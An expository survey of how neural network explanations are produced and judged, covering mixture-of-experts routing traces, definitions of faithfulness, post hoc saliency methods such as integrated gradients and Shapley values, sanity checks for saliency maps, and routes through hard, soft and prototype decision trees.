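# Explanations produced by a neural network's forward pass: routing traces and path-dependent attributions

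## What a forward pass records and what makes an explanation faithful

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple comparisons. A forward pass is one run of that series, during which the network does not learn. Some models make discrete choices during the pass, or add up their output from separate parts, and engineers can record these choices and parts as the model runs. The record can serve as an explanation. For example, it might show that a loan application failed the second question in a decision tree, that a word went to expert 41, or that a concept added 1.2 to the answer's score.

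Such records are an alternative to post hoc saliency methods, which researchers apply to a trained model to score how much each pixel or word mattered. The case for the built-in record is that it comes from the computation itself, whereas a saliency score comes from a second procedure that may misdescribe the model. It is hard to say whether this makes the record a better explanation, partly because people use "path", "faithful" and "built in" to mean several different things.

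### From input to output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers, each of which revises it using the surrounding tokens. The vector at a given layer is the token's hidden state. After the last layer, the model takes the hidden state $h$ and, for each token $y$ in its vocabulary, multiplies $h$ entry by entry with a stored vector $W_y$ and adds up the products. The sum, $\ell_y = h^\top W_y$, is the logit of $y$, its score as the possible next output. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. Raising one logit by 1 multiplies that token's odds against any other token by about 2.7.

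Many networks contain gates, which let a signal through or block it. The most common is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It returns positive numbers unchanged and returns zero for negative ones, so for any input it is either on or off.

A mixture-of-experts model makes coarser choices. Where an ordinary model has one large sub-network in a layer, this design has many smaller ones, called experts. For each token, a router scores all the experts, keeps the few with the highest scores and blends their outputs. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) noted in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* that the ten top-ranked language models with disclosed architectures all used this design.

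Every value in a forward pass is held in computer memory at some point, so a log could record them all, but some would take much more space than others. *T1* (2026), a report on training a 122-billion-parameter model to work at a computer terminal, gives the size of a routing trace as 1,536 bytes per token (8 experts in each of 48 layers, at four bytes each), or about 48 MiB for a session of 33,000 tokens. The router has to choose these experts anyway, so recording its choices adds no arithmetic. Storing one hidden state per layer would take 256 times as much space if each held 4,096 two-byte numbers.

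Engineers keep these traces for training rather than for explanation. They generate text with one piece of software and train the model on it with another, and the two do not always pick the same experts. RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026), a training system, keeps the routing identical across both for this reason. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured the size of the mismatch. They had a model answer 2,048 mathematics problems in one engine, then ran the same text through a second engine. About 10% of the router choices differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The mismatch comes from rounding, because computers get slightly different sums when they add the same numbers in a different order. When two experts are nearly tied for the last slot, that small difference decides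 which one runs.

A routing trace therefore describes one run on one piece of software, and recomputing it later may produce a different one. The same experiment gives evidence that the choice of experts matters. When Ma and colleagues forced the second engine to use the recorded experts, the divergence between the two engines' output probabilities fell by half, to about the level seen in a model without experts. Their method reuses only the selection and recomputes the blending weights. A list of selected experts without those weights doesn't show which experts dominated the output and which barely contributed.

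### Four things called a path

In a decision tree, the path is the sequence of tests applied to an input. For example, an applicant with an income of at most 30,000 and debts of at least 5,000 goes left at the income test, then left again at the debt test, and ends at "refuse".

In a ReLU network, a path starts at one input, runs through one unit in each layer and ends at the output. It is active if every gate along it is on. *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* (2020) gives the example of a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three units, which has 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 paths. If one gate in each layer is off, eight paths can still be active. The network's output is the sum over the active paths of each path's input value times the weights along it. *Disentangling deep neural networks with rectified linear units using duality* (2021) describes the active paths as a subnetwork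 that changes from input to input. The number of paths grows rapidly with network size, and a network with 100 inputs and ten hidden layers of 1,000 units has 10³². In practice, a log lists the gates, and the active paths are worked out from them.

In a mixture-of-experts model, the path is the sequence of experts that process a token from layer to layer. Ye and colleagues include only the top-scoring expert in each layer. Such models usually run several experts per layer, so this path omits part of the trace.

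The fourth path runs through the space of inputs. Integrated gradients, a well-known saliency method, follows a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual photograph. At many points along the line, it measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel, then adds up the results. The forward pass that produced the answer used none of the partly darkened images in between. The tree branch, the active connections and the expert sequence are events in that pass, whereas the analyst constructs the line of inputs, which changes with the baseline. The term "path-dependent attribution" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies the path.

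The three real events also differ in how much of the output they determine. The path through an ordinary decision tree determines the output completely, since every input that reaches the same leaf gets the same answer. The on/off pattern of a ReLU network determines the formula for the output, but the result still depends on the input values. An expert sequence determines only which sub-networks ran, and the output depends on how they transformed the hidden state.

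### Faithful and plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. In their example, a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation of it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge acts on reasons that played no part in the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg think this may be the worst case.

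Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore measures only its plausibility. Showing that people work better with an explanation does not establish that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking highlights and do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

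The opposite failure could occur in the systems that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) considers, in which one network writes a hidden state out as text and a second rebuilds the hidden state from that text. The text could become a private code, with each word standing for some direction in the hidden state. The second network would then rebuild the state perfectly, but no person could understand the text. The paper also argues that any check on an explanation must be able to refute it.

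*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) judges an explanation by whether people who have read it get better at guessing what the model will do with similar questions. To test this, an observer sees the model's answer to a question, once with the explanation and once without, and each time predicts the model's answer to a slightly altered question. A prediction is correct if it matches the model's answer, even when that answer is wrong.

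### Five conditions

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) at Guide Labs, a company that trains interpretable language models, define faithfulness in terms of prediction. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, they call an attribution faithful for a stated family of interventions and within a stated tolerance. They then list five conditions that a model must meet to count as inherently interpretable. The numbers in the examples below are invented.

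| Condition | Requirement | Example | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables that receive credit take part in computing the output | A "sports" variable feeds the logit; a separate detector that merely finds sports in the hidden state would not qualify | Causal |
| Agreement | The attribution predicts the effect of an intervention | It credits "sports" with 1.2 of a logit, and switching "sports" off lowers the logit by 1.2 | Causal |
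| Validity | Training covered the states that the intervention creates | Blanking a word with a mask token is fair if training included masked text | Causal |
| Interpretation | The human label describes what the variable encodes | A variable with the label "sports" fails if it also carries information about gender | Semantic |
| Coverage | The credited variables account for a set share of the prediction, with the rest in plain view | Concepts that supply 0.5 of a logit of 6 fail, because an unlabelled remainder supplies 5.5 | Semantic |

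An attribution agrees with an intervention when $|\Delta\ell_y - \hat{\Delta}\ell_y| \le \xi$. Here $\Delta\ell_y$ is the change in the logit when someone carries out the intervention, $\hat{\Delta}\ell_y$ is the change that the attribution implied beforehand, and $\xi$ is the tolerance.

The distinction between causal and semantic faithfulness separates two kinds of error that look alike from the outside. In the gender example, the attribution value is correct, because switching the variable off has exactly the predicted effect. Only the label is wrong, because the variable also carries information that the label doesn't describe, a problem researchers call leakage.

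If a model computes its logit as a plain sum of concept contributions, as Guide Labs' Steerling-8B does, the error tolerance for predicting the effect of a concept edit can be zero. This applies only to edits made where the contributions are summed. Deleting a word from the input can change every concept value at once, and the original contributions don't show what the new logit will be.

Madsen and colleagues define a token's importance as the drop in the logit when a mask replaces that token. This score is correct by definition for that one mask, because masking is how it is measured. It becomes a real prediction only when several tokens are masked together, and the effects of masking each word in a phrase like "not bad" need not add up. Proponents of inherent interpretability acknowledge that the definition covers less than the name suggests. They describe it as a guarantee for specified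 queries and make no claim about every neuron.

### Same outputs or same steps

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. They call it explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values also match the model's activations at each layer.

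If a pocket calculator adds digit by digit and carries, a complete table of sums would reproduce all its answers but be wrong about how it works. The error shows up when something breaks, because a fault in the carrying spoils many sums, while a misprint in the table spoils only one.

The most complete record of the real computation on an input $x$ is a log of every value the network computed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that this log is even a formal proof that the network's output on $x$ is what it is. For a model with 48 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, the log holds nearly 200,000 numbers per token, not counting the gates, and well over a hundred million for a page of 700 tokens. All of them are correct, but the log is useless to a reader, who can't learn from it why the model gave this answer and not another. In their view, a good explanation compresses, and how far it should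 compress depends on whether the reader wants a safety guarantee or a rough means of steering the model.

### What "built in" leaves open

Any record that a person can use therefore omits most of the computation, possibly including the parts that mattered. A routing trace is native, since the experts it lists did produce the output. But an experiment can't test it until someone adds a prediction, such as that the answer would change without expert 41. Testing that prediction by forcing the token to a different expert may put the model in a state that training never covered. "Expert 41" is also only an index and doesn't describe what the expert does. Ye and colleagues show that part of each hidden state has no influence on the router, though the chosen expert still processes it, so the trace can't account for the whole output.

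The usual definition of a built-in explanation requires nativeness and little else from the five conditions. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) counts a method as intrinsic if its interpretable components lie on the computation path, so that changing them changes the output. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) warns that a network with a dedicated structure for contributions can still produce unstable and inconsistent ones, because the values inside it may encode spurious correlations.

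Some neural networks classify graphs and pick out part of the graph as their explanation. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves that, under idealised conditions including perfect accuracy, training such a network to its optimum yields what the paper calls trivial explanations, which can fail to distinguish two classifiers that follow different rules. Jacovi and Goldberg call inherent interpretability "a claim until proven otherwise" and want it tested in the same way as any post hoc method.

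Whether a recorded path is more faithful than a saliency map depends on what the explanation is supposed to be faithful about, which interventions are used, and which rival method is compared on the same test. The loan applicant's path records exactly which conditions the tree checked and whether the applicant's data met them. It doesn't show how a higher income would have changed the output, because a higher income leads to a branch that the path never entered.

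## How post hoc saliency methods assign importance

Post hoc saliency methods address changes whose effects the loan applicant's path does not show, such as a higher income. They treat a trained model as a function $f$ that turns input features $x_1, \dots, x_n$ into a score, such as the logit of "dog", and credit each feature according to how $f$ responds when the feature changes. The methods often disagree because changing a feature slightly can have a very different effect from removing it.

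The function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ illustrates the disagreement. Its output is 1 at the input (1, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0), which represents the absence of both features. Changing only one feature from 0 to 1 leaves the output at 0, so it isn't obvious how to divide the credit between them.

### Small changes

The gradient method scores each feature by the derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the output changes when $x_i$ changes slightly and the other features are held fixed. One backward pass through the network computes all of these derivatives. For the product at (1, 1), both derivatives are 1.

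The gradient can be zero for a feature that affects the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 for larger $x$. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, even though changing $x$ to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

Gradient times input multiplies the output's derivative with respect to each feature by that feature's value. In a linear model such as $3x_1 + 2x_2$, this recovers each term exactly. For the product $x_1x_2$ with both inputs equal to 1, it assigns 1 to each feature, for a total of 2, although the output is 1.

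Grad-CAM applies the gradient inside the network. An image network of the convolutional type slides small filters over the picture, and each filter $k$ produces a grid $A^k$ of its responses at different positions. Grad-CAM takes the grids of the last such layer, averages the gradient of the class logit over each grid to get one weight per filter, and adds up the weighted grids, keeping only positive totals:

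$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial \ell_y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

Here $Z$ is the number of positions in the grid. The map $M$ shows roughly where the late-layer evidence for a class is. It may have only 7 by 7 cells, which software stretches to cover the whole photograph. Akhtar and Jalwana (2023), in *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution*, consider this resolution mismatch a weakness of the whole family of methods.

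### Removals and averages over removals

Occlusion replaces one feature, or one patch of an image, with a baseline value and records the drop in the output. For the product, it again gives each feature a score of 1. Both scores are correct, since removing either feature alone takes the output from 1 to 0, but they are not shares of the output, because they add up to 2.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, do produce shares. Suppose the features arrive one at a time, and each receives credit for the change in output when it arrives. The Shapley value averages that credit over all $n!$ possible orders $\pi$:

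$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi} \big[v(S_{\pi,i} \cup \{i\}) - v(S_{\pi,i})\big]$$

$S_{\pi,i}$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. In the product, whichever feature comes first gets 0 and the other gets 1, so each averages 0.5. With more than a handful of features, there are too many orders to go through, so in practice software samples some of them. Even sampling is slow for images. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a single order takes 10,000 runs of the model for a 100-by-100-pixel image.

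Defining $v(S)$ is harder, because most models can't run with features missing. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of filling in the missing values. The conditional approach averages over cases that match the known features, so it can credit a feature the model never uses if that feature helps predict one the model does use. The interventional approach draws the missing values without regard to the known ones. It never credits an unused feature, but it can give the model impossible inputs. For example, if a model's third feature always equals the product of the first two, changing only the third creates an impossible input, and the model's response to it still affects the explanation.

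People can exploit the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP, a common Shapley estimator, generates. Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and co-workers built models that discriminated illegally on realistic cases but behaved differently on those inputs, so the resulting explanations made the models look fair.

The product example shows a different flaw in the conditional approach. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent with mean zero, and someone adds an exact copy of $x_2$ to the list of features. Under the formula of Kumar and colleagues, the credit of $x_1$ rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and $x_2$ and its copy get 1/6 each, even though the model's outputs haven't changed.

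### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients avoids the flat-gradient problem by collecting gradients all the way from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

A program approximates the integral by a sum over evenly spaced points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to bring the sum within 5% of the integral.

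For the product $x_1 x_2$, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which equals $\alpha$ on this line. Integrating $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 gives $x_1$ an attribution of 0.5, and by symmetry $x_2$ also gets 0.5.

Any other piecewise smooth path $\gamma$ from the baseline to the input also gives each feature $i$ an attribution, $\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial \gamma_i}\frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$. For example, take $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 1)$. If $x_1$ moves first, the output stays at 0 because $x_2$ is still 0, so $x_1$ gets an attribution of 0. Then $x_2$ moves from 0 to 1 with $x_1$ already at 1, and gets an attribution of 1.

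| Method | What the number means | Credit to $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Rate of change for a tiny nudge | 1 and 1 | (rates, not shares) |
| Gradient times input | The feature's term if the model were linear with its current slopes | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Occlusion | Drop in output when this feature alone goes | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Shapley value | Average change when the feature arrives, over all orders | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
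| Integrated gradients, straight path | Change collected while both features grow together | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
| Path integral, $x_1$ first | Change collected while each feature moves in turn | 0 and 1 | 1 |

Path methods all satisfy completeness, meaning that the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. This guarantee covers only one intervention, replacing the entire input with the baseline. When features interact, an additive attribution cannot match the effect of every removal. Integrated gradients gives $x_1$ a credit of 0.5, for example, yet removing $x_1$ alone lowers the output by 1. No other split would fix this, because removing $x_1$, removing $x_2$ and removing both each lower the output by exactly 1, while attributions of 1 each would sum to 2.

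Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight path with axioms. One is symmetry, which requires equal credit for features with interchangeable roles and equal values. This rules out credits of 0 and 1 for the product. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the 2017 uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) offers four replacement sets of axioms, each of which singles out integrated gradients within a class of methods. Choosing the straight path can still look arbitrary. For the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, at the input (1, 3) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives $x_1$ all the credit, while the Shapley value splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two methods "somewhat subjective".

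"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" also proposes implementation invariance, an axiom that requires identical attributions for two networks that give the same output on every input. A method that satisfies this axiom couldn't distinguish a calculator that carries digits from one that looks up sums in a table. That makes sense if the explanation is meant to cover behaviour, but it means that integrated gradients can't reveal which steps a network took. A routing trace records some of those steps but doesn't assign credit to input features.

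### Choosing the baseline and the path

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and carries no signal, such as a black image. A score near zero isn't enough on its own. In the product example, the baselines (0, 0) and (0, 2) both have an output of 0, but the straight path from (0, 2) credits $x_1$ with 1.5 and $x_2$ with −0.5.

If the baseline is a black image, a black pixel always gets zero attribution because the formula multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$. This happens even if the pixel belongs to the black dog that the model recognised. For text, the usual baseline is a vector of zeros, which doesn't correspond to any word. The attribution then depends on how the model responds to inputs unlike any in its training, which is a failure of validity.

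Akhtar and Jalwana look for a baseline closer to the input. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and a straight line from a black image to the input crosses many linear pieces whose weights have nothing to do with the final answer. They cite Srinivas and Fleuret's proof that a saliency map for such functions cannot, in general, both be complete and depend on the input only through the piece it lies in. To address this, they use a baseline with nearly the same score as the input, so that the two are more likely to lie in the same piece. But completeness then makes the attributions sum to almost zero, so they no longer divide up the score that most users want explained.

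Other work changes the path from the image to the baseline. *Ablation Path Saliency* (Sagemüller and Verdier, 2022) describes a path as a sequence of masks that gradually replace the image with the baseline. Integrated gradients uses the sequence in which every pixel fades at the same rate, but one can instead search for the sequence that keeps the classification intact for as long as possible.

In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) use a path from baseline to image that adds large shapes before fine texture. They decompose the difference between the image and the baseline by singular value decomposition and add the largest components first. They say that this order is optimal only for reconstructing the image, and that neither their path nor the straight line is guaranteed to give faithful attributions. *Path-Sampled Integrated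 Gradients* (2026) keeps the straight line but gives less weight to gradients near the baseline, which reduces the variance caused by noisy gradients.

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) also keeps the straight-line path. At each step, the method divides the change in output among the pixels with weights proportional to $\exp(g_i^2/\tau)$, where $g_i$ is the pixel's gradient and $\tau$ is a setting that evens out the weights. Under slight changes to the input, its maps were on average about 47 times as stable as those of the next-best method. On three tests of faithfulness, which check whether high-scoring pixels affect the output, its average lead was only 0.44%. The formula may be one reason why stability improved so much more than faithfulness. The weight is never zero, so a pixel that the model ignores still gets some credit,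 and with a very large $\tau$ every pixel gets the same credit, which would make the map extremely stable but uninformative.

*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026) presents Reveal-IG, a method whose path runs through probability distributions instead of single images. Every pixel starts as random noise around an average value. The centre of the noise then shifts towards the pixel's real value while its spread shrinks. At each stage, the method averages the model's output over random samples and credits each pixel with its contribution to the change in that average.

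Their two-variable experiments show the problem Reveal-IG is meant to fix. They moved a bump in a function around a circle, always far from the point whose output they were explaining. The integrated-gradients attribution at that point changed substantially whenever the bump crossed the straight line between the baseline and the point. Reveal-IG showed a weaker version of the same effect. On photographs, most of the integrated-gradients attribution came from early in the path, far from the real image, whereas most of the Reveal-IG attribution came from late in the path.

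Murphy and Shrestha then tested 1,000 ImageNet photographs on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. One measure, Sensitivity-n, is the correlation between the summed attribution of a random set of pixels and the change in the logit when those pixels are removed. Reveal-IG scored highest at 0.080, against 0.036 for the next-best method and 0.020 for integrated gradients. A perfect score would be 1, so even the best attributions were very weak predictors of the effect of removing random pixels. Results on tabular data were mixed, and KernelSHAP beat Reveal-IG on several measures. Reveal-IG is also slower, at about 1.1 seconds per image against 0.165, and its noise model ignores correlations between pixels. Its attributions add up to a change in the average output over noisy inputs, which can differ from the output that the user saw.

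### Do the maps depend on the model?

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) presented the best-known evidence against saliency methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. A map that stays the same under either change can't show what the network learned.

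The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU during the backward pass, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. Integrated gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, because both methods multiply by the image, but the pattern of positive and negative attributions was lost almost immediately.

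Later work weakened the conclusions about individual methods. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that ordinary test photographs show one centred object, so a trained and an untrained network may both produce maps of that object whatever the method. They trained a network on pairs of pictures, such as an espresso next to a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for the untrained one, so it passed the check. In a rerun on images and text, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified was sensitive to randomised weights.

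Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that the check gives noisy maps good scores. Two maps of random noise don't resemble each other, so a method that outputs only noise scores very well. They also argued that a faithful map should partly survive when the upper layers are randomized. If the unchanged lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, for example, the output can't depend on it, and the lake should stay blank in the map. In their occlusion tests, guided backpropagation clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients, which is the opposite of the 2018 ranking. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two repaired versions of the check, one that averages out noise and one that drops the biased similarity measure.

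The principle behind the checks has held up, since an explanation that doesn't depend on the model can't explain it. But the checks are a poor way to rank methods, because passing shows only that a map depends on the weights somehow, not that it predicts the effect of any intervention.

### Smooth maps and the explanation gap

Raw gradient maps look grainy, and many methods smooth them. SmoothGrad, for example, averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue that such methods in effect explain a smoother substitute model $\tilde f$ in place of $f$. They define the explanation gap as the squared distance between the two models' gradients, added up over the data:

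$$\text{gap} = \int \sum_i \Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial \tilde f}{\partial x_i}\Big)^2 dx$$

Researchers cannot access the substitute model directly, so as a proxy they measure how far each method shifts the saliency map's average spatial frequency from that of the plain gradient. Finer detail corresponds to higher frequency. In a convolutional ReLU network, the plain gradient had a frequency of 0.390 on their scale. SmoothGrad lowered it to 0.286, a gap of 0.104, and Grad-CAM's gap was 0.097. Integrated gradients barely changed the frequency. On a pretrained ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's gap was 0.130 and SmoothGrad's only 0.017, so the effect of smoothing on frequency depends heavily on the network.

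They also trained the convolutional network with a smoothed version of ReLU. This network's plain gradient had a frequency of 0.202, smoother than anything the post hoc methods achieved on the original network. The gap was zero because the map used the gradient itself rather than a substitute.

However, the gap only measures how far a map departs from the plain gradient. The gradient itself therefore scores zero, even where it is flat and misses a feature that accounts for the whole output. Average frequency, the stand-in for the gap, is a looser measure because two maps can have the same average frequency and highlight different pixels. These measurements are good evidence that a tidy map may show something other than the model's local slopes, but they don't establish that the grainy map better predicts what happens when someone removes part of the image.

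### What the methods do well

Post hoc methods work on existing models. As Akhtar and Jalwana point out, they don't interfere with a model's design or training, so they don't reduce its accuracy. Gradient methods need access to the network's internals, but occlusion and Shapley sampling need only its outputs.

Some post hoc saliency methods also measure a well-defined quantity exactly. The gradient is the output's rate of change at the input. Occlusion gives the effect of one specified replacement, and the Shapley value, when computed in full, is a feature's average effect over all the orders in which features can be added. In a linear model with a zero baseline, occlusion, the Shapley value, integrated gradients and gradient times input all give the same numbers. They differ when the model's response to a feature is nonlinear or its features interact, and then the user has to decide which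 change matters.

An imperfect attribution can still expose a fault in a network. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given target. Several atoms in one molecule received identical credit although they had different neighbours, which made no chemical sense. The cause was the network's architecture, which didn't fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

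## Decision trees: recorded routes and the credit assigned along them

The route through a decision tree, from test to test at its nodes and on to an output at a leaf, shows the steps that the model took. Saliency methods don't show these steps when they divide credit among inputs. However, the route doesn't show how much each feature mattered, and the usual ways of calculating that need more information than the route contains.

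### The route through a hard tree

Laberge and Pequignot (2022), in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*, write a tree's output as a sum over every route $P$ from the root to a leaf:

$$h(x) = \sum_P v_P \prod_{e \in P} R_e(x)$$

Here $v_P$ is the value at the end of the route, and $R_e(x)$ is 1 if the input passes along branch $e$ and 0 otherwise. A hard tree sends each input one way at each node, so one product in the sum is 1 and all the others are 0. In their example, the input (3.4, 0.2, 2) goes left because its second feature is at most 0.5, then right because its third feature is above 1.33. The tree never tests the first feature on that side, so its value of 3.4 has no effect. The route guarantees the same output for every input with the same two test results, a guarantee that no saliency map provides.

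Even with this guarantee, a route can include tests that didn't affect the output. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) describes a function that returns $c_1$ when $x_2$ is negative, and otherwise returns $c_2$ or $c_3$ depending on the sign of $x_1$. A tree that tests $x_2$ first can stop there if $x_2$ is negative. A tree that tests $x_1$ first computes the same function, but it records an $x_1$ test for every input. Both records are exact, but a reader who treated every recorded test as a reason for the output would be wrong about the second tree when $x_2$ is negative, because the output is $c_1$ whatever the sign of $x_1$.

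Li, Song and colleagues (2022) point out in a survey of neural trees that an input sent down the wrong branch of a hard tree cannot go back. Practitioners also rarely rely on one tree, and instead use random forests or gradient-boosted trees, which combine the outputs of many. A model with 100 trees of depth 6 can record 600 tests for one prediction. Each test is simple, but hardly anyone could read them all and say what drove the result.

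### Soft trees

In a soft tree, every node sends the input both ways, with weights that add up to 1. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, used one as a readable substitute for a neural network. Each node $i$ has a filter $w_i$, with one weight per pixel, and a bias $b_i$. The probability of going right is

$$p_i(x) = \sigma\big(\beta(x \cdot w_i + b_i)\big)$$

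where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ controls how sharp the choice is. Each leaf holds a fixed set of class probabilities. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the branch probabilities on the way to it.

The tree can answer with its most probable leaf alone or with an average of all its leaves, weighted by their probabilities. With a single leaf, the explanation is the list of filters on one route. Frosst and Hinton found averaging slightly more accurate, but the explanation then involves every filter in the tree, which at depth 8 means 255 filters instead of 8, so they chose the single leaf.

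The difference can be large even when each node assigns a high probability to one branch. If each of the eight nodes on the best route assigns probability 0.9 to the branch taken, the whole route has a probability of 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. In an averaged model, more than half the weight would come from leaves not on that route.

Frosst and Hinton trained the tree partly on the output probabilities of a neural network, a technique called distillation. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a tree of depth 8 scored 94.45% when trained on the true labels alone and 96.76% with distillation. The network itself scored 99.21%, so the tree and the network must have given different answers on at least 2.45% of the test images. The route explains how the tree reached its answer, but it isn't evidence of how the network reached its own. Frosst and Hinton say that the tree works in a completely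 different way.

Some of the filters are easy to interpret. One near the bottom of a digit tree detects ink in the two places where adding it would turn a 3 into an 8. At the root of a tree for Connect Four positions, the filter separates games with pieces at the edges from games with pieces in the centre. Because each test is linear, a reader could multiply each pixel by its weight to see exactly how much each one contributed to the choice, though a digit requires 784 products per node.

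### Neural trees

Linear filters on raw pixels don't work well for photographs. Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, first run the photograph through a convolutional network, which turns it into a 7 by 7 grid of vectors. Each node of their model, ProtoTree, stores a prototype $p_n$, a vector taken from a patch of a training image. The node finds the grid vector $z^*$ closest to the prototype and sends the image right with probability

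$$\exp(-\lVert z^* - p_n \rVert)$$

The similarity score is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 if nothing in the photograph resembles the prototype. The user sees a series of pictures showing, for example, that a red chest and a black wing are present, a black stripe near the eye is absent, and the bird is a scarlet tanager.

ProtoTree is trained with soft routing, but following only the most probable route gives nearly the same answers as using every leaf. On photographs of 200 bird species, averaging over all leaves gave 82.20% accuracy and the most probable route gave 82.19%. The two methods chose the same species for 99.9% of the images. The average route had about eight tests. Most leaves had learned either a single species or an almost uniform distribution over all species, and Nauta and colleagues pruned the uniform ones. An ensemble of five trees raised accuracy to 87.2%, but a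 reader may have to go through up to 45 tests.

The tests are harder to understand than the pictures suggest, because each one measures a distance between two vectors of 256 numbers. Nauta and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't always clear why the model rated an image as similar to a prototype, and that prototypes near the root are sometimes less meaningful than those near the leaves. Their software illustrates a test by enlarging the 7 by 7 similarity map to the size of the photograph and cropping the photograph around the best match.

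Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, tested whether these patches show what the model used. They might not, because one grid vector can depend on pixels from the entire photograph. The researchers made alternative patches with two saliency methods, one based on SmoothGrad and one that passes the similarity score back through the network layer by layer. They then deleted the highest-ranked pixels, up to 2% of the image, and measured the effect on the similarity score. The saliency methods produced more faithful patches than ProtoTree's own method.

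Imprecise patches affect what users conclude about the model. Nauta and colleagues noticed a prototype that showed a green leaf and separated grey catbirds from black terns, and they took such cases as a sign that ProtoTree reveals learned biases. Xu-Darme and colleagues found that the imprecise patches often suggest a bias that largely disappears with more faithful patches. In one of their examples, the model seemed to compare only tree branches, but it was also using the bird. ProtoTree's route still recorded the tests exactly, but a post hoc method better showed what each test responded to.

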